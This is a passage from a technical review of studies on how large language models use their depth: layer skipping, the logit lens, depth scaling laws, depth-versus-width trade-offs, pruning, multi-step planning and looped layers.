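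Training SSMs on the alternating blocks would help separate the effects of model and task. Two SSM layers are enough for any number of blocks, so if SSMs learned a two-layer solution from random weights, the difficulty would lie mainly in the shuffles.

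## Measurements of how large language models use their layers

Nobody knows how many layers ordinary text requires, so studies of large language models approach the question indirectly. Some disable layers in trained models, and others train models with equal parameter counts but different depths. These studies all use transformers, so their results may not apply to SSMs or hybrids.

### Skipping layers

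In nearly all current language models, a layer adds to a running vector, the residual stream, and does not replace it. If $h_l$ is the vector at some position before layer $l$, then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ comes from the layer's attention and $m_l$ from its feedforward network. One can therefore leave out a layer and still run the rest.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed what each later layer added, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half, so the late layers hardly build on each other's results. Skipping a late layer still affected the predicted next token about as much as skipping an early one.

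The contrast was starker when they skipped a layer only for the first part of the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some of this is unavoidable, because skipping a layer for one token can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers. That would explain a gradual decline towards the top, but not a change around the middle.

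Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions also began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as "guess-then-refine". The early guesses are mostly very common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. When the answer to a factual question has several tokens, the first takes more layers to predict than the others.

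Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use their later layers more for harder problems, as would be expected if they built up answers step by step. For 20 questions at each level of difficulty, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later tokens. The average did not rise with the number of facts a question combined or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. Qwen 3 32B, unusually, began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40, but it also used a fixed number of layers regardless of the problem.

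Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned such observations into numbers for the Qwen 2.5 family. They looked for the point at which a model stops computing and starts refining, using three definitions:

- layers switch from cancelling parts of the residual stream to reinforcing it;
- the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum;
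- the two predictions' top five tokens overlap by more than 30%.

The table shows how far up the stack each point lies for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

| Model size | Layers | Reinforcing begins | Difference halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Larger models have more layers on both sides of the point, in roughly the same proportions. But the share of the model that only refines depends on the definition. For the largest model, it is about a quarter by one definition and a twentieth by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the halving point was at 7% on GSM8K and 89% on harder competition problems.

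Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use a larger share of their layers. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect either. In all four models in the table, reinforcing began three to five layers later on GSM8K than on an easier language test, but it began earlier on the competition problems than on GSM8K.

### Many layers doing similar work

A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one cannot do, or spread the same computations over more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on one pair of models, using linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model looked like a stretched version of the smaller one.

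Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found the same pattern in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained at many sizes, with the formula

$$\text{loss} = E + c_m\, m^{-a} + c_\ell\, \ell^{-b} + c_D\, D^{-g},$$

where $m$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $E$ the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth, $b$, came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the part of the loss that is due to limited depth.

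Averaging across layers would produce such a law. Suppose each of the $\ell$ layers estimates the whole correction and contributes $1/\ell$ of it, with an independent error of about $1/\ell$. The errors partly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt{\ell}\cdot 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near the best prediction, loss grows with the square of the error, so the added loss is proportional to $1/\ell$. If the layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, the exponent in fully trained toy models would be 3, far from the measured value.

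The residual stream also changed as averaging predicts. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the middle layers changed the vector by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors for the other 0.4% stopped changing early, and the tokens that Liu and colleagues checked in this group were the first in their documents. In deeper models of the same family, each middle layer made a smaller change.

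Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes the law to how attention selects relevant tokens, but also says this may not be the only cause.

A model that averages across layers can also compute in sequential steps. Liu and colleagues found that when Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle". A model may need only a few such sequential steps and use its remaining layers to make each one more accurate.

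### Depth against width

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after controlling for width. But their regression did not control for the amount of training data, and the deeper models may have had more of it.

Training models of equal size avoids part of this problem. Jackson Petty and colleagues did this in 2023 to test compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Csordás and colleagues later cited the result as showing that depth doesn't help, while Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, cite it as a sign that deeper models may generalize better. Both could be right if adding layers stops helping after the first few.

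The averaging law implies a best shape. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, and if both exponents are 1, the loss for a given number of parameters is lowest when

$$\frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}.$$

Width and depth should then grow in proportion. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that GPT-3, Pythia and Chinchilla models have shapes close to this optimum.

Fahim and Karim (2026) disagree in *The Depth Delusion*. By their fit, ten times as much computing power calls for 2.2 times the width but only 1.3 times as many layers. At around 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model's. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, but that difference is probably too small to explain the result.

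The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found the opposite at 1 billion parameters, where 36 layers consistently beat 9. These results are compatible if the best depth lies between the extremes. The most detailed comparison suggests that the best depth also depends on how the layers connect. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, tuning the learning rate for every design. The table compares three of them.

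| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect when skipped | Strong effect when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Pre-LN is the standard design. Hyper-connections keep four residual streams and mix them, and Full AttnRes lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the upper three quarters of the 32-layer models. The first of these gives the share of pairs in which skipping the lower layer changed the upper layer's contribution by more than 45%, and the second gives the share in which swapping the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

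With the standard design, trading width for depth made the model slightly worse, and most late layers were nearly interchangeable. The other two designs, Full AttnRes and hyper-connections, kept improving up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, Full AttnRes still improved with depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did. *Depth Memory* (2026) reports another design that improved steadily with depth at this size, though at 400 million parameters it did best with moderate ratios of depth to width.

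Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, two recent open-weight models, use related designs. It isn't clear that they gain as much from depth, because more restricted variants of the two designs did best at 20 and 24 layers. In one of these variants, which used a block setting from Kimi K3, the first eight of 32 layers each reread the input without using the others' results. Depth also takes time and memory. Going from 16 to 70 layers at the same parameter count raised the number of operations for a text of 4,096 tokens by almost half.

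There are at least two explanations for why extra layers add so little in older designs. One is that the residual stream in Pre-LN models grows with each addition, so a late layer can hardly change its direction. Another, from Yu and Zhang (2026) in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique*, is that repeated attention leaves later layers with less to distinguish. They proved that it makes the vectors at different positions increasingly similar, at a linear rate in depth. They also proposed a way to remove the excess similarity and tested it in small experiments. Their analysis concerns why the original design is hard to train at great depth, whereas the skipping experiments used models that had trained successfully.

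### What pruning reveals

If late layers only refine a model's prediction, deleting them should do little harm. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that doing so severely reduced its performance on mathematics.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether retraining could restore the performance lost by removing layers. They removed a quarter of each model's layers and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers the original models had written. Llama 3.1 8B recovered 91% of its performance on classification tests but at most 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Fine-tuning every parameter on GSM8K training problems did not close the gap.

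| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Multiple-choice tests had therefore made the deleted layers look more dispensable than they were. But this doesn't show that mathematics needs more sequential steps, because pruned models also failed at sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, which can't require 30 layers. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, did not regain the original's accuracy on these sums even after its developers retrained it on 94 billion tokens.

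The deleted layers probably held weights the model used for arithmetic. Pruning shows which weights a particular model relies on, but a depth theorem concerns every possible setting of the weights. Testing whether a task needs the depth would require training the shallower model from scratch.

### Planning without writing anything down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task closer to those in the theorems, with a known number of steps. The model receives the shuffled edges of a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches and has to name the first node on the branch to a given endpoint. It can't tell the branches apart near the centre, so it has to trace the path back from the endpoint. The researchers gave no credit for intermediate steps and trained each model on a single path length.

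| Model | Longest path learned or solved |
|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer still failed at four steps when it had 16 or 32 layers. Even at one lookup per layer, four steps require far fewer layers than that, so a lack of depth can't have been the obstacle. In earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. Large models that had learned five steps also solved some paths of up to eight, although they learned nothing when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps.

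This limit applies to what models learn in training when only a complete solution is rewarded. A result for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, is also weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of that year.

Csordás and colleagues found another sign that training matters. Models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same problems barely changed how it used its layers.

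### Running the same layers again

Looping a block of layers adds steps without adding parameters, and so separates two things that an ordinary extra layer provides together. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all applied 20 layers to each token, but looped the middle block one, two, four or eight times and made it correspondingly shorter. They then estimated an effective number of parameters,

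$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts the parameters in the loop, $N_{\text{once}}$ those outside it, and $r$ the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 0, repeating the block would be useless. If it were 1, a repeated block would be as good as new layers.

The estimate of $\varphi$ was 0.46. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Extra passes therefore help even without new weights, though much less than new layers do. Adding hyper-connections between the passes raised $\varphi$ to 0.65.

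These figures measure average loss. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal training compute in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at recalling facts but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, have around 3 billion parameters and were trained on the order of a trillion tokens. *Looped World Models* (2026) says that Ouro performs as well as models two to three times its size, and that models like Huginn improve predictably when they run more loops after training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of improvement unreliable, especially in Ouro.

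### Refinement or rare need

One interpretation of these measurements is that a model does its real computation in a limited number of steps and uses the other layers to refine the result. The interchangeable late layers, the stretched copy of the smaller Qwen model and the $1/\ell$ law all support this, as does the finding that harder questions don't shift computation towards later layers.

Another is that some inputs need nearly every layer but are too rare to show up in averages. Suppose one token in a thousand needs the full depth, and a shallower model's loss on that token is 5 higher. The average loss would rise by only 0.005, less than a quarter of the difference between the two Pre-LN models in the table. Csordás and colleagues guarded against this by recording the largest effect of each skipped layer instead of the average, but their ten problems could easily include no such token.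 The pruning results also show how much damage a multiple-choice benchmark can miss, though they don't show that reduced depth caused the damage.

A worst-case theorem supports neither interpretation. It guarantees that a shallower model fails on some input, but it doesn't show how often such inputs occur in text, and many of the bounds apply only to inputs far longer than any real one. It also doesn't show how a trained model uses its layers. The theorem would still hold if a 64-layer model had learned a function that ten layers could compute.

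To decide between them, researchers could train models of several depths from scratch, with the same number of parameters and on the same text, mixed with problems whose minimum number of steps is known. The training data would need both short and long problems, because otherwise the models might never learn the method. The researchers would then measure accuracy separately for each number of steps, without letting the models write out intermediate steps. If extra layers only refine, accuracy should improve by similar amounts on all the problems. If rare inputs need the extra layers, the gain should be concentrated on the longest problems, and each added layer should raise the number of steps at which the model starts to fail, as it did for the small transformers that followed hops.
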